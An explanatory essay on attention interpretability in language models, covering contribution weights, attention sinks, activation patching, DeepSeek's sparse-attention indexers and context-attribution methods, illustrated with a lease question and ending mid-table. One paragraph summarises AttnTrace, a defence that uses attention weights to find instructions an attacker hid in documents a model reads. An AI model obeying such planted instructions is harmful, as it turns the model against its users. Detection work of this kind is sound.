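
The output is 0.59. Token B supplies 85% of it, although A has nine times the weight.

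Whether B matters more than A depends on how we measure it. If we set a token's value to zero and keep the weights, the output changes by 0.09 for A and 0.50 for B. But if we remove a token, the other one's weight rises to 1, because the weights have to add up to 1. The output is then 0.1 without B and 5 without A. Removing A makes far more difference because A adds little to the output but takes up weight that B would otherwise get. Setting a value to zero measures what a token adds to the output, while removing the token also measures its effect on the others' weights.

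Real values are vectors, so their direction matters too. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measure how much of a layer's output each token supplies:

$$c_{ij}=\frac{\langle o_i,\,a_{ij}v_j\rangle}{\|o_i\|^2}=a_{ij}\cdot\frac{\|v_j\|}{\|o_i\|}\cdot\cos(o_i,v_j)$$

Here a is the attention weight, v is the value after the layer's last learned transformation, o is the output, and the double bars give a vector's length. The cosine is 1 if the value points the same way as the output, 0 if it is at right angles and −1 if it points the opposite way. The contributions add up to 1. In the example they are 0.15 for A and 0.85 for B. If B's value were −5, the output would be −0.41 and the contributions would be −0.22 and 1.22. A's contribution would be negative because its value would point the opposite way from the output.

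In Llama 3.1 8B, attention weights alone explained only 5.5% of the variation in these contributions. Leaving out the first token of each text raised this to 45%, and also accounting for direction raised it to 83%.

Cunningham and Cirone then tested four models of similar size by setting the values of some tokens to zero and measuring how much worse the models predicted text. Zeroing the tokens with the largest contributions worsened predictions more than zeroing those with the largest attention weights, at every removal rate they tried. Zeroing the tokens with the smallest contributions worsened predictions less than zeroing those with the smallest weights. This is good evidence that contributions are the better guide, although setting values to zero favours a measure of what each token adds.

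### Attention sinks

The first token distorts these figures because language models often give it a great deal of weight, whatever the text is about. Researchers call such tokens attention sinks. Dangal and Shakya (2026) came across the effect while measuring how attention falls with distance in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*. In three small models, the average weight on a token 80 places back was 82% to 92% lower than on a token five places back. However, the token 100 places back happened to be the first token, and in two of the models it received about 2.6 and 3.7 times the weight of the token five places back.

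The usual explanation is that a head must assign its attention weight somewhere, even when no token is useful. The first token's value vector is close to zero, so putting the weight there has little effect on the head's output. Token A in the example behaves this way.

Cunningham and Cirone found that the sink does more than absorb weight. Its value vector tends to point slightly away from those of the other tokens, which tend to point slightly towards each other. When they shrank the sink's value vector towards zero in Llama, the model's predictions got steadily worse. They suggest that the sink cancels some of the clutter from irrelevant tokens. Clutter can build up in a long text, since a weight of 0.00001 on each token in a 30,000-token lease adds up to 0.3.

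A head's output was smallest at some sink weight below 1, which fits this explanation. If the sink's value were zero, the output would shrink steadily as the sink's weight rose to 1. But if the sink has a value of −0.25 and the other tokens have an average value of 1, for example, they cancel exactly when the sink's weight is 0.8, and the output is −0.25 when the weight is 1.

The model therefore depends on the sink. The lawyer can't learn anything about the lease from this, because the sink is usually a marker that begins every text and would be the same whatever the notice clause said.

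### From one layer to the whole model

Even an exact account of what each position adds to one layer does not show how that position affects the model's answer. Llama 3.2 3B, one of the models that Dangal and Shakya tested, has 28 layers with 24 heads each, which gives 672 attention weights for each pair of positions. Averaging these weights can hide a single important head, while choosing the highest can pick out a head whose output later layers do not use.

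Information can also pass from one layer to the next without any attention weight. Each layer adds its output to the vector already at a position, so much of the old vector passes straight through, along what is called the residual path. Between attention layers, other parts of the network transform each vector separately and can amplify or discard what an attention layer brought in.

Attention weights are also hard to interpret because attention layers mix information between positions. At the start, the vector for "months" in the notice clause holds information about that token only. After one attention layer it can also hold information about "three", and after several more it may hold a summary of the clause. If a head in the twentieth layer puts most of its weight on "months", it may be using the information about "three" stored there, so the lawyer cannot tell from the weight alone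 which word's information the head is using.

### The debate of 2019

Researchers argued about these problems in 2019, mostly using models simpler than today's. A typical model used a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word and carries information along, so each word's vector also reflects the words around it. A single attention layer then averaged these vectors, and the model classified the text from the average.

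Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient, which measures how sensitive the prediction is to a small change in the word's vector, and the effect of leaving the word out. These two measures agreed well with each other but often only weakly with the attention weights.

Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights in trained models. They shuffled the weights, and they searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that would leave the prediction almost the same. They often found such weights, and argued that a heat map can't explain a prediction if very different weights would produce the same prediction.

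Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a weaker standard. They asked only whether the weights showed which positions mattered to the rest of the model, regardless of what information those positions held. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the classification changed.

Removing the position with the highest attention weight usually had more effect than removing a random one. But in models that weighted whole sentences, removing the highest-weighted sentence left the classification unchanged for about 86% to 91% of texts. Serrano and Smith suggest this is partly due to overdetermination, since several sentences in a question about sport may each be enough to show its topic.

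They therefore removed positions one after another until the classification changed. If the attention weights ranked positions by importance, removing the highest-weighted positions first should have changed it quickly. But removing positions in order of their gradients often changed it with fewer removals. In every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the number of texts where the gradient ranking needed fewer removals was at least 1.6 times the number where the attention ranking did.

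When Serrano and Smith left out the mixing, so that each vector represented only one word, the attention weights did about as well as the gradients. Models that mixed each word with only two neighbours on either side fell in between, needing fewer removals than the recurrent models. This is the most useful result of the debate for reading a heat map, because it shows that the weights are more informative when each vector mixes in fewer surrounding words.

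Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found Jain and Wallace's comparison with other measures convincing but objected to their search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, whereas a trained model computes its weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network. In one film review praising "brilliant and moving performances", the search had moved all the weight to a single arbitrary word. No one had shown that a model could learn to produce such weights across a whole dataset.

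They also argued that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false. Similarly, a jury may have relied on the witness it says it believed, even if another witness's testimony would also have been enough to convict.

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. In the first, they forced the model to weight all words equally, which lowered its F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, by less than 0.01 on two news datasets. Learned attention was hardly necessary for those tasks, so changing it could reveal little about whether it explains predictions. They then trained the same model eight times from different random starting points to see how much attention weights vary without deliberate changes. The weights varied considerably on one medical dataset, which made the large differences Jain and Wallace had found there less impressive.

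For the third test, they gave the weights to a simple network that read each word in isolation. In the fourth, they trained an adversary, a complete model that had to match the original's predictions while keeping its attention weights as different as possible. They also gave the adversary's weights to the simple network. The table shows its F1 scores on predicting diabetes from hospital records and on judging film reviews:

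| Weights the simple network used | Diabetes | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.888 |
| From the original model | 0.753 | 0.905 |
| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.700 |

The original model's attention weights helped another network that shared none of its other parameters, so they carried information about which words matter for the task. The adversary's weights usually helped much less, although on a third dataset, about anaemia, they helped just as much.

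This shows that the weights are not arbitrary, but not that a particular prediction depended on the words with the highest weights. A word can be good evidence for a diagnosis in general and still make no difference to one patient's result. The adversarial models also matched the original models' accuracy with clearly different weights, though the differences were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that this "should provide pause" to anyone looking for the one faithful explanation of a prediction in a heat map.

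Mixing may explain much of the disagreement. If several positions hold the same information, a model can shift attention weight between them without changing its prediction. The prediction may still depend heavily on the word the information came from.

### Following the strongest route

To use attention weights in a deep model, we have to combine them across layers. An early method, rollout, multiplies the weights along every route by which information could pass from a token to the answer, then adds up the results. A related method, attention flow, treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates how much could flow from the token to the answer.

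Jin, Dong and Li (2026), in *RIFT*, use only the best route. They treat each step as a wire with an electrical resistance. At each layer, information either stays at its position or moves to a later one. The conductance of a step from position j to position i in layer ℓ is

$$c_\ell(i,j)=\tfrac12\left(\bar a^{\,\ell}_{ij}+\delta_{ij}\right)$$

where ā is the attention weight averaged over the layer's heads, and δ is 1 if the information stays where it is and 0 if it moves. The δ represents the residual path. The resistance of a step is 1/c, and the score of a token at position s is

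$$\text{RIFT}(s)=\left(\min_{P}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{1}{c_\ell(j_\ell,j_{\ell-1})}\right)^{-1}$$

The minimum is over all routes P that start at s and end at the answer's position after L layers. A program can find this minimum for every token at once by working backwards from the last layer.

Staying in place adds between 1 and 2 to a route's total at each layer, while a move with average weight a adds 2/a. A move with a weight of 0.4 therefore adds 5, and a move with a weight of 0.02 adds 100. In a model with 28 layers, a route with one move also has 27 steps in place, which add 27 to 54 altogether, so one move with a low weight can add more than all the other steps combined.

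To test the scores, Jin and colleagues replaced words and measured how much the model's preference for its answer changed. This measure is close to the definition of use. Some prompts contained records such as "river: M" among unrelated text and asked for one of the letters. Others asked questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. They tested twelve words in each prompt, replacing each one twice with a different random word of the same kind.

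Across 576 prompts and four models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families, the scores had an average rank correlation of between 0.52 and 0.68 with the measured effects, depending on the model and type of prompt. On this scale, 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Rollout, attention flow and distance from the answer never exceeded 0.37.

A correlation of 0.6 is less modest than it may look, because the effects of two different replacements for the same word had a correlation of only 0.59 to 0.71. How much a model uses a word depends on the replacement it is compared with, so a score computed without the replacement cannot predict the effect perfectly.

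The methods that add up all routes did badly because they mostly measured a token's position. In a 28-layer model, there are 28 routes to the answer from the token just before it and about 3 × 10²⁷ from a token 100 places back. Early tokens have so many routes that they score highest even if each route is weak. In the Qwen3 models, attention flow ranked the tested words in exact order from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 prompts.

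Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, also got better results by focusing on strong links. Their method takes the highest weight on a token in each layer and multiplies these across the layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, it ranked the words containing the correct answer higher than rollout did, with a score of 0.60 against 0.15. This score measures how well a method finds the words people would expect, which may not be the words the model used. But their method also identified influential words better than rollout did when they removed words in order of importance.

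Much of RIFT's success comes from separating relevant records from irrelevant ones. On the artificial prompts, simply marking the relevant records would have given a correlation of 0.65 to 0.70, higher than RIFT's 0.52 to 0.63. Among the remaining words, which had small effects, RIFT's correlation was only 0.19 to 0.33. It did better on Wikipedia, where it ranked the answer word first in 115 of 128 prompts and did fairly well on the other words.

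A simpler score also did fairly well, trailing RIFT by 0.03 to 0.20. It averages the attention weight from the answer's position to a word over the heads in each layer, then takes the highest layer's value. In these tasks, a high attention weight was therefore evidence that the model used the word. But the prompts had at most 307 tokens, the answers were single tokens, and the largest model had four billion parameters. It is unclear how well the result carries over to a fifty-page lease or a long answer.

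In *AttnTrace*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) used attention weights on longer prompts to find instructions that an attacker had hidden among the documents a model reads. They averaged only the highest weights in each passage, because even an influential passage has many tokens that get little weight. On one set of questions, 95% of the passages they flagged were malicious, and they flagged 95% of the malicious passages. A method based on removing passages scored 80% on both measures.

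They also found that weights spread out when several passages would each be enough to produce the response. If a lease gives the notice period in both a summary and a clause, each may get less weight than it would alone. To reduce this effect, Wang and colleagues repeatedly score random subsets of the passages, so that these passages appear together less often.

### Checking a route with activation patching

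Jin and colleagues found that the best route from the word containing the answer nearly always had a single move. In the Qwen3 models on the artificial prompts, that move usually happened in one layer, the twentieth of 28 in the two smaller models. They suggest that information from the word may reach the answer's position in that layer, but they have not tested this by changing anything inside the models.

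Activation patching can test whether a model uses a particular input. An activation is an internal state of the network, such as the vector at one position after one layer. An experimenter replaces an activation with the corresponding one from a run on a different input and observes the effect on the output.

For the lease, the experimenter would run the model on a copy whose notice clause says "six months" and save its internal states. Next, they would run the model on the original, but insert one saved state, such as the vector at the number in the notice clause after the tenth layer. If the answer changes towards "six", that state carried information that made a difference to the answer. The size of the effect is

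$$\text{patch effect}=\frac{m_{\text{patched}}-m_{\text{original}}}{m_{\text{copy}}-m_{\text{original}}}$$

where m is the model's preference for "six" over "three". If m is −4 for the original, 4 for the copy and 2 after patching, the effect is 6/8, or 0.75.

Repeating this at different layers would test the proposed route. If attention moves information about the number to the answer's position in the twentieth layer, patching the number's position should work only before that layer, and patching the answer's position should work only after it. The experimenter could also patch a single head's output to test whether that head carries the information.

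Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, used patching on a small transformer that classifies elliptic curves, which are given by equations such as y² = x³ + ax + b. The model predicts whether a curve has rank 0, which means finitely many solutions in fractions, or rank 1, which means infinitely many. Its input is a list of 128 numbers computed from the curve, a₁ to a₁₂₈, and it is right about 99% of the time.

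The attention weights were highest for numbers with a prime index, such as a₁₁ and a₁₃. This makes mathematical sense, because the numbers at prime positions determine all the others. But the weights were a poor guide to which primes mattered most:

| Input | Patch effect | Weight in one first-layer head |
|---|---|---|
| a₃₁ | 0.034 | below 0.01 |
| a₁₃ | 0.031 | 0.095 |
| a₁₉ | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| a₁₁ | below 0.01 | 0.101 |

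The most influential input, a₃₁, received almost no weight in this head, and the input with the most weight had little effect. A heat map of one head can therefore be misleading. Another head may have given a₃₁ more weight, so the table does not show that the model used a₃₁ without attending to it. All the effects are small because the model combines evidence from many inputs.

In the second layer, the effect of patching was concentrated at the one position from which the model reads its answer. By then, the useful information had apparently moved there from the rest of the list.

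A patch that doesn't change the output is harder to interpret. Kadem and Zheng (2026) review experiments on attention heads in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* and point out that two components may do the same job and that later components can compensate for a missing one. Patching one state at a time can therefore miss a route that the model uses, just as changing one exam mark at a time can fail to reveal that a mark was used.

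### Changing the weights

Patching usually replaces the content at a position. An experimenter can also keep the content and change how much attention weight the position gets. Morgan and colleagues did this in their image network, and forcing the weights towards one corner at the right moment affected the network's reports.

Dangal and Shakya suspected that small grammatical words and punctuation marks help to carry information across a sentence, so they added a bonus to the attention scores of these tokens in every head and layer of four language models. With the largest bonus, the average attention weight on these tokens five places back rose by 16% to 24% in the two models for which they report figures.

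Predictions did not improve as Dangal and Shakya had expected. Two of the models showed no significant gain. A third did slightly better at short distances and slightly worse at long ones, and the fourth seemed to get worse, though they ran that test with only two random seeds. Some models did better with commas inserted between content words, to mimic clause boundaries, than with random words inserted. Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens help through the information the model builds up at their positions, not through the amount of attention they receive.

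This is plausible, but the test was fairly crude. The 16% to 24% increase was only from about 0.011 to between 0.013 and 0.014, and the researchers did not check that the weights had changed at the longer distances. Boosting every head at once could also have disrupted some heads while helping others.

Another of their arguments seems mistaken. They compared how well two models recalled one of several made-up facts, and say the result contradicts what the fall in attention with distance would predict. But the model whose attention fell less, OPT-1.3B, also recalled the facts better, as one would expect if attention helped recall. At a distance of 80 tokens, it got 84% correct, against 58.5% for the other model.

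Attention weights can also be similar when a model behaves differently. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined instructions not to use a particular word. When the model had the strongest tendency to use the word, it gave the phrase "Do not" an average weight of 0.006 whether or not it followed the instruction. The forbidden word got 0.011 when the model used it and 0.012 when it did not. The paper describes attention weights as "a *routing* signal, not a direct indicator of information use". *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, of several kinds of intervention, the one that received the most attention had no effect on behaviour. However, it compared only 36 matched cases and measured attention in a single layer.

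Both studies averaged the weights over heads, so they could have missed a difference in one important head. They are still evidence against the common practice of treating averaged weights as a measure of influence.

### When weights are evidence of use

Attention weights are most informative when the answer copies something from the prompt, the information appears in only one place, and a strong link connects that place to the answer. The lawyer's question roughly fits these conditions. If the token "three" in the notice clause has a much stronger link to the answer than the same token in the rent review clause, the notice clause is probably the source. An easy way to confirm this would be to change the notice clause to "six months" and see whether the answer changes.

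A low attention weight is weak evidence that the model did not use an input. An employer could not prove that a hiring model ignored an applicant's stated sex by showing that the model gave the statement little weight. The information might have reached other positions in an early layer, or one head might have given it a high weight while the average across heads stayed low. Only a weight of exactly zero blocks a link between positions, and every path from the statement to the answer would have to be blocked. In an ordinary transformer language model, the only positions given zero weight by design are those later in the text.

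Whether weighting tokens by degree counts as selection depends on the response. If the response is the layer's output in the first example, 0.59, both tokens contribute, so the layer excludes neither. But suppose the next part of the network answers "yes" if that output is above 0.3. Setting A's value to zero lowers the output to 0.50, and the answer stays "yes". Setting B's value to zero lowers it to 0.09, and the answer becomes "no". Relative to these changes, the answer depends on B and not on A, even though the layer gave both some weight. Graded weights can therefore produce an all-or-nothing difference in which inputs guide a response, as they did for the ideal observer in Posner's task.

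By the functional criterion, a language model can select the notice clause over the rent review clause even if no layer ignores either clause. This selection is distributed, because it depends on the attention weights, the values and everything that later layers do with them. A single attention layer is not a selection stage, because softmax reduces a position's share without making it zero, and the residual path carries information around the layer.

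## Language models that pick a limited set of tokens to read

An ordinary attention layer gives every earlier token at least a little weight. Many newer language models use sparse attention, in which each layer reads a limited number of earlier tokens and gives the others a weight of exactly zero. If the lawyer could list the tokens the model selected while writing "three", the list might seem to show which clauses the model had not used.

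### How DeepSeek's indexer chooses tokens

Sparse attention exists to save computation. An ordinary layer compares each token with every earlier one, so a text twice as long takes about four times the work. The Chinese company DeepSeek describes its solution in the technical report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). Before the main attention runs, a small network called the lightning indexer gives every earlier token s a score for the current token t:

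$$I_{t,s}=\sum_{j=1}^{H} w_{t,j}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(q_{t,j}\cdot k_s\right)$$

The indexer has H heads. It computes the queries q and weights w from the current token's vector, and the key k from the earlier token's vector. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so if two heads have query-key products of 2 and −1 and weights of 0.5 and 0.8, the score is 0.5 × 2 + 0.8 × 0 = 1. The main attention then reads only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, which is 1.6% of a 128,000-token text. *IndexCache* (2026) explains that every layer scores all the earlier tokens and makes its own selection.

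DeepSeek built the model from an earlier one with ordinary attention. It first froze that model and trained only the indexer, on 2.1 billion tokens, to imitate the main attention. The target for each token t is a distribution p, which is the sum of the attention weights over all heads, rescaled to add up to 1. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_t\,\|\,\mathrm{softmax}(I_t)\big)$$

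where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they differ. DeepSeek then switched on the selection and trained the whole model on another 943.7 billion tokens. The indexer still learned only to match the attention weights, now just for the selected tokens, while the rest of the model learned to predict text.

The indexer therefore learns which tokens would get a high attention weight, and these may differ from the tokens that would change the answer. It may pick attention sinks and miss a token with a low weight but a large value vector. In two examples from *LISA* (2026), a similar indexer mostly picked recent tokens, along with some punctuation and sinks.

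DeepSeek found no substantial loss of quality on short or long texts compared with the earlier model. In an independent test on long documents, an experimental version scored four points higher. The indexer still compares every pair of tokens, but this takes little computation. According to *DeepSeek Cuts Inference Costs*, the experimental version processed inputs of more than 7,000 tokens two to three times faster. However, Zhang and Chen (2026) warn in *Lost in a Few Heads* that sparse attention can change what a model relies on in ways that don't show up in overall accuracy.

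### Successors in 2026

DeepSeek's next models select summaries instead of single tokens. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), about half of the layers compress the text to a quarter of its length and select 512 of the resulting summaries in the smaller model, or 1,024 in the larger one. These layers alternate with layers that compress every 128 tokens into one summary and read all the summaries. Nearly all layers also read the last 128 tokens uncompressed. With a million tokens of text, the larger model needs 27% as much computation per token as V3.2.

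*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) drops the layers that read a summary of everything. Some of its 40 layers run a full indexer, some rescore entries that an earlier layer prepared, and others reuse an earlier layer's selection. In the second half of the network, the first indexer also produces a shortlist of, for example, 16,384 positions, and later indexers can choose only from that list.

Other developers have adopted similar designs. *LatentIndex* (2026) tests indexers that select up to 2,048 tokens in DeepSeek-V3.2 and Zhipu AI's GLM-5. *DoSA* (2026) lists several more, including MiniMax-M3, which combines a learned indexer with attention to whole blocks of text. Meituan's LongCat reserves part of its selection for the start of the text and the most recent tokens, according to *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026).

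### What "not selected" proves

A token can shape the answer even if the position that produces the answer never reads it. *Unique Hard Attention* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified transformer in which each position selects one earlier position per layer and adds that position's vector to its own. Suppose such a model has two layers and three positions: "three", "months" and the last position, which produces the answer. Each vector is a single number, which starts at 3 for "three" and at 0 for the others.

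| Position | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "months" | Reads "three": 0 + 3 = 3 | Reads "three": 3 + 3 = 6 |
| Last position | Reads "months": 0 + 0 = 0 | Reads "months": 0 + 3 = 3 |

In each layer, a position reads values computed before that layer. The last position never reads "three", but the model answers 3, and if we replace "three" with "six", the answer becomes 6. The number reaches the last position through "months".

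Real models seem to carry information in this way too. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) examined how a suggestion in the prompt influences a model's answer. The tokens that scored highest for influence were mostly whitespace, punctuation and words from the question, and the paper suggests that the influence may pass through them. Experimenters who block attention to a passage therefore have to account for other tokens that may carry its information. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) blocks attention in this way and acknowledges that the method neglects the passage's effect on the tokens that follow it.

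An unread token can also affect which tokens the layer reads, because the indexer scores it. Suppose three tokens score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the layer reads the highest-scoring two. If we replace the third token with one that scores 0.8, the layer reads the replacement instead of the token that scored 0.7. The answer may then change, although the layer never read the original third token.

This effect is more limited than in the text classifiers, where a selector can encode its whole decision in its choice of words. In DeepSeek's formula, a token's score depends only on its own vector and the current token's. If an unread token changes but stays outside the top 2,048, the layer reads the same tokens and its output at that position doesn't change. InfLLM-V2, a method that Zhang and Chen study, instead makes each head's scores add up to 1 over the whole text before it combines the heads, so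 a change in an unread passage can alter the ranking of the others.

To find out whether an unselected token had any influence, we can work backwards from the answer. *INTRA* (2026) describes a sparse layer as a graph with an arrow from each token to every token that reads it, so influence has to follow the arrows. Let S(t) be the set of positions that position t reads in a given layer, including any that it always reads. Let R after the last layer, L, contain only the answer's position. For each layer ℓ, going backwards, add every position that a member of R reads:

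$$R_{\ell-1}=R_\ell\cup\bigcup_{t\in R_\ell}S_\ell(t)$$

An unselected token has no influence on the answer, relative to a given replacement, if both of these conditions hold:

- The token is not in R₀, so there is no route from it to the answer through any layer.
- The replacement does not change what any position in R reads, in any layer.

The positions in R₀ then start with the same vectors as before, and every layer computes the next vectors in R from the same inputs, so the answer must be the same. In the example, R₀ contains all three positions, and "three" fails the first condition.

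If the answer has several tokens, the conditions must hold for each one, because later tokens can read earlier ones. The replacement should also have the same number of tokens as the original. Otherwise it shifts the rest of the text and, in DeepSeek-V4, changes which tokens the model compresses together.

Few tokens in a typical prompt are likely to meet the first condition. In V3.2, the answer's position reads 2,048 positions, and each of these can read 2,048 others in the layer below. Two layers therefore give about 4.2 million routes, more than enough to reach every token of a 30,000-token lease, although many routes will overlap. Within the first 2,048 tokens of a text, every position reads everything before it, so the selection excludes nothing from a short prompt. In DeepSeek-V4, no earlier token can meet the condition, because every second layer or so reads a summary of the entire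 text.

Much sparser attention would leave fewer routes to check. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) found that training a model to have sparser attention substantially reduced the number of heads needed to explain 90% of its behaviour on a copying task.

The second condition is harder to check because it requires running the model on the altered prompt, and anyone who has done that can compare the model's answers to the original and altered prompts directly. The conditions are therefore more useful for explaining how an unselected clause can affect the answer than for showing that it doesn't.

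### How well selection tracks use

No published study appears to have tested whether the selected tokens are the ones whose removal or replacement changes the answer. Researchers usually compare the selection with full attention. *LatentIndex*, for example, measures the share of full attention weight that falls on the selected tokens, relative to the best possible selection of the same size. In *You Only Index Once* (2026), 2,048 selected tokens, a sixteenth of the text, accounted for about 80% of the full attention weight, and the model predicted text almost as well as with full attention. The other 20% therefore mattered little on average, though it may have mattered a lot for a particular answer.

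Another approach is to hide a fact in a long text and check whether the model selects it. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that in one layer, the indexer selected 58% of the tokens in the line with the fact for tokens in the question, compared with 22% in the average line. The indexer clearly favours the relevant line, but it also selects plenty of text that is probably irrelevant to the answer.

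*Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared how well small models selected passages with how accurately they answered. The models were trained on texts of up to 8,000 tokens. In 32,000-token texts containing several similar facts, one sparse design found the right fact 89% of the time and another only 10%. As texts grew longer, the weaker design became much less likely to rank the passage with the evidence first, while the stronger one changed little. This correlation suggests that poor selection causes wrong answers, but does not prove it.

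Zhang and Chen come closest to a causal test by leaving the text unchanged and altering what the model selected. In their main task, the model must find one fact among many similar ones. MiniCPM4.1-8B, which selects blocks of text with InfLLM-V2, found the right fact 54.1% of the time in texts of about 64,000 tokens, compared with 97.1% when it used full attention.

The selector rates a passage by the average of its keys, which can obscure a single decisive token. Suppose one token in a passage of 32 would score 10 and the others 0. The average is about 0.3, so the passage ranks below one in which every token scores 1, even though softmax would give that one token over 200 times the weight of the entire second passage. When Zhang and Chen ranked passages by their exact attention weights instead, without letting the model read more of them, accuracy rose to 97.5%.

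Using the better selection only for the answer's tokens raised accuracy to 80.0%. Accuracy reached 97.5% only when the question's tokens used it too. Some of the information therefore reached the answer indirectly, as in the two-layer example, through question tokens that had read the fact before the model wrote anything.

A model may not use a passage it selects. Full attention in just three heads restored accuracy to 97.5%, but full attention in all the other heads raised it only to 61.8%, so most of the model could read the right passage without much benefit. DeepSeek-V3.2, which selects single tokens, had no such loss of accuracy on this task.

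DeepSeek publishes its models' parameters, so an experimenter could directly test whether selection predicts use. They could ask V3.2 questions about long documents, record every selection and calculate R₀ for each answer. They could then replace one sentence of the document at a time with another of the same length and measure how much the answer's probability changes.

If replacing sentences that the answer's position never read often had large effects, a list of its selections would be a poor guide to which sentences the model uses. If replacing many of the sentences it did read had no effect, selection would be weak evidence that the model used a sentence. The experimenter should also check whether selection predicts the effects better than a sentence's distance from the answer does, and replace some sentences in pairs in case either one alone is enough to produce the answer. Replacing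 a sentence with no route to the answer should have exactly zero effect unless the replacement changed a selection. Rounding differences between runs could obscure this, but *DeepSeek-V4* describes software that reproduces results bit for bit.

### Many selection stages in one model

Each indexer is a selection stage, because it passes some tokens to its layer's main attention and blocks the rest. But it makes a separate selection for every position, so a model with an indexer in each of its 60 layers would make 1.8 million selections while reading a 30,000-token lease. Together, the indexers do not form a single selection stage for the whole model, because one selection can include a token that another excludes.

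Sharing selections between layers does not solve this. In the two-layer example, each position already makes the same selection in both layers, and "three" still determines the answer. The shortlist in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash comes closer to a single stage because it limits what many later layers can select. But the first 20 layers have already processed the text by then, so an entry on the shortlist may contain information from tokens that are not on it.

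A single stage would have to select tokens once for all positions, before the first layer, which amounts to deleting the other tokens from the prompt. Blocking attention to those tokens may not be enough. *Jevidence* (2026) points out that some Qwen models also have linear-attention layers, which have no attention weights to block, so a hidden token could still influence the output through them.

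## Removing passages to see which ones an answer depended on

A user can test whether a language model's answer depended on a particular passage in the supplied documents by deleting that passage from the prompt and checking how likely the model still is to give the same answer. Deletion is the surest way to keep the model from reading the passage, and the user doesn't need to know the model's attention weights or which tokens its layers selected.

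*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "context attribution" for the general task of scoring the parts of a prompt by how much they contributed to the answer. This differs from looking for passages that support the answer. If the lawyer's model misreads the notice clause and answers "two months", the clause led to that answer even though nothing in the lease supports it.

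### Three ways to score a passage

Let v(S) measure how strongly the model favours its original answer when the prompt contains only the passages in S. A common choice is the logarithm of the answer's probability. The simplest score for a passage, called leave-one-out, is how far v falls when only that passage is missing. If N is the full set of n passages, the score for passage i is

$$\text{LOO}_i=v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})$$

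Scoring n passages this way takes n + 1 runs of the model. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) proved that far fewer runs can be enough for a long prompt. Estimating the scores to within about ε takes a number of runs proportional to √(log(1/ε))/ε, regardless of the number of passages. Up to a constant factor, that is about 15 runs for an error of 0.1 and 215 for an error of 0.01. They also proved that no method that gets the same kind of information from each run can do substantially better.

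The proof assumes that v changes smoothly as passages gradually fade out of the prompt, so that a few terms of a series approximate it well. Each run also takes more computation than an ordinary one because it calculates derivatives. The only test used a prompt with 12 short passages, and Liaw and colleagues acknowledge that removing each passage in turn may be faster for that prompt.

ContextCite removes many passages at once. In each run, it keeps or drops every sentence with equal probability and records the log-odds of the original answer, y = log(p/(1 − p)). It then fits a linear model to the results of, for example, 32 runs:

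$$\min_{b,\,w}\;\sum_{r=1}^{32}\Big(y_r-b-\sum_i w_i z_{ri}\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_i|w_i|$$

Here z is 1 if run r kept sentence i and 0 if it didn't, b is a constant, and w is the sentence's score. The last term pushes small scores to exactly zero. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences, because the number of runs needed grows mainly with the number of sentences the answer depends on, which is usually small.

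In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) tested how well attribution scores predict the effect of removing random sets of sentences. For ContextCite, the rank correlation was between 0.77 and 0.97 across three models and three sets of questions and summaries. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that average attention weights were less dependable, doing almost as well as ContextCite in one model but quite poorly in another.

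A third score, the Shapley value, comes from game theory. It is the average effect of adding a passage, over all the orders in which one could add the passages to an empty prompt:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

An exact calculation requires v for every possible set of passages, which for 50 passages means about 10¹⁵ runs. Researchers therefore estimate the Shapley values from a sample of sets or compute them for a simpler system. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler system that predicts each token of the answer by finding similar places in the supplied text and looking up which token came next. The Shapley values are exact for this system, but the language model may rely on other passages. In Trinh and colleagues' tests, TokenShapley's scores had a correlation of only 0.11 to 0.56 with the effects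 of random removals.

Researchers can also choose each set of passages based on the results of earlier runs. Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) did this with 40 runs per question in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*. In 78% of cases, the sentence their method scored highest was one that people had marked as supporting the answer, compared with 68% for estimated Shapley values.

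### Two passages with the same information

Suppose the lease states the notice period both in a summary on the first page and in the notice clause. To keep the arithmetic simple, let v be 1 if the model answers "three months" and 0 if it doesn't. The first row of the table shows what happens if either passage alone is enough for the model to give that answer. The other rows show two different situations.

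| Situation | Neither passage | Summary only | Clause only | Both | Leave-one-out scores | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
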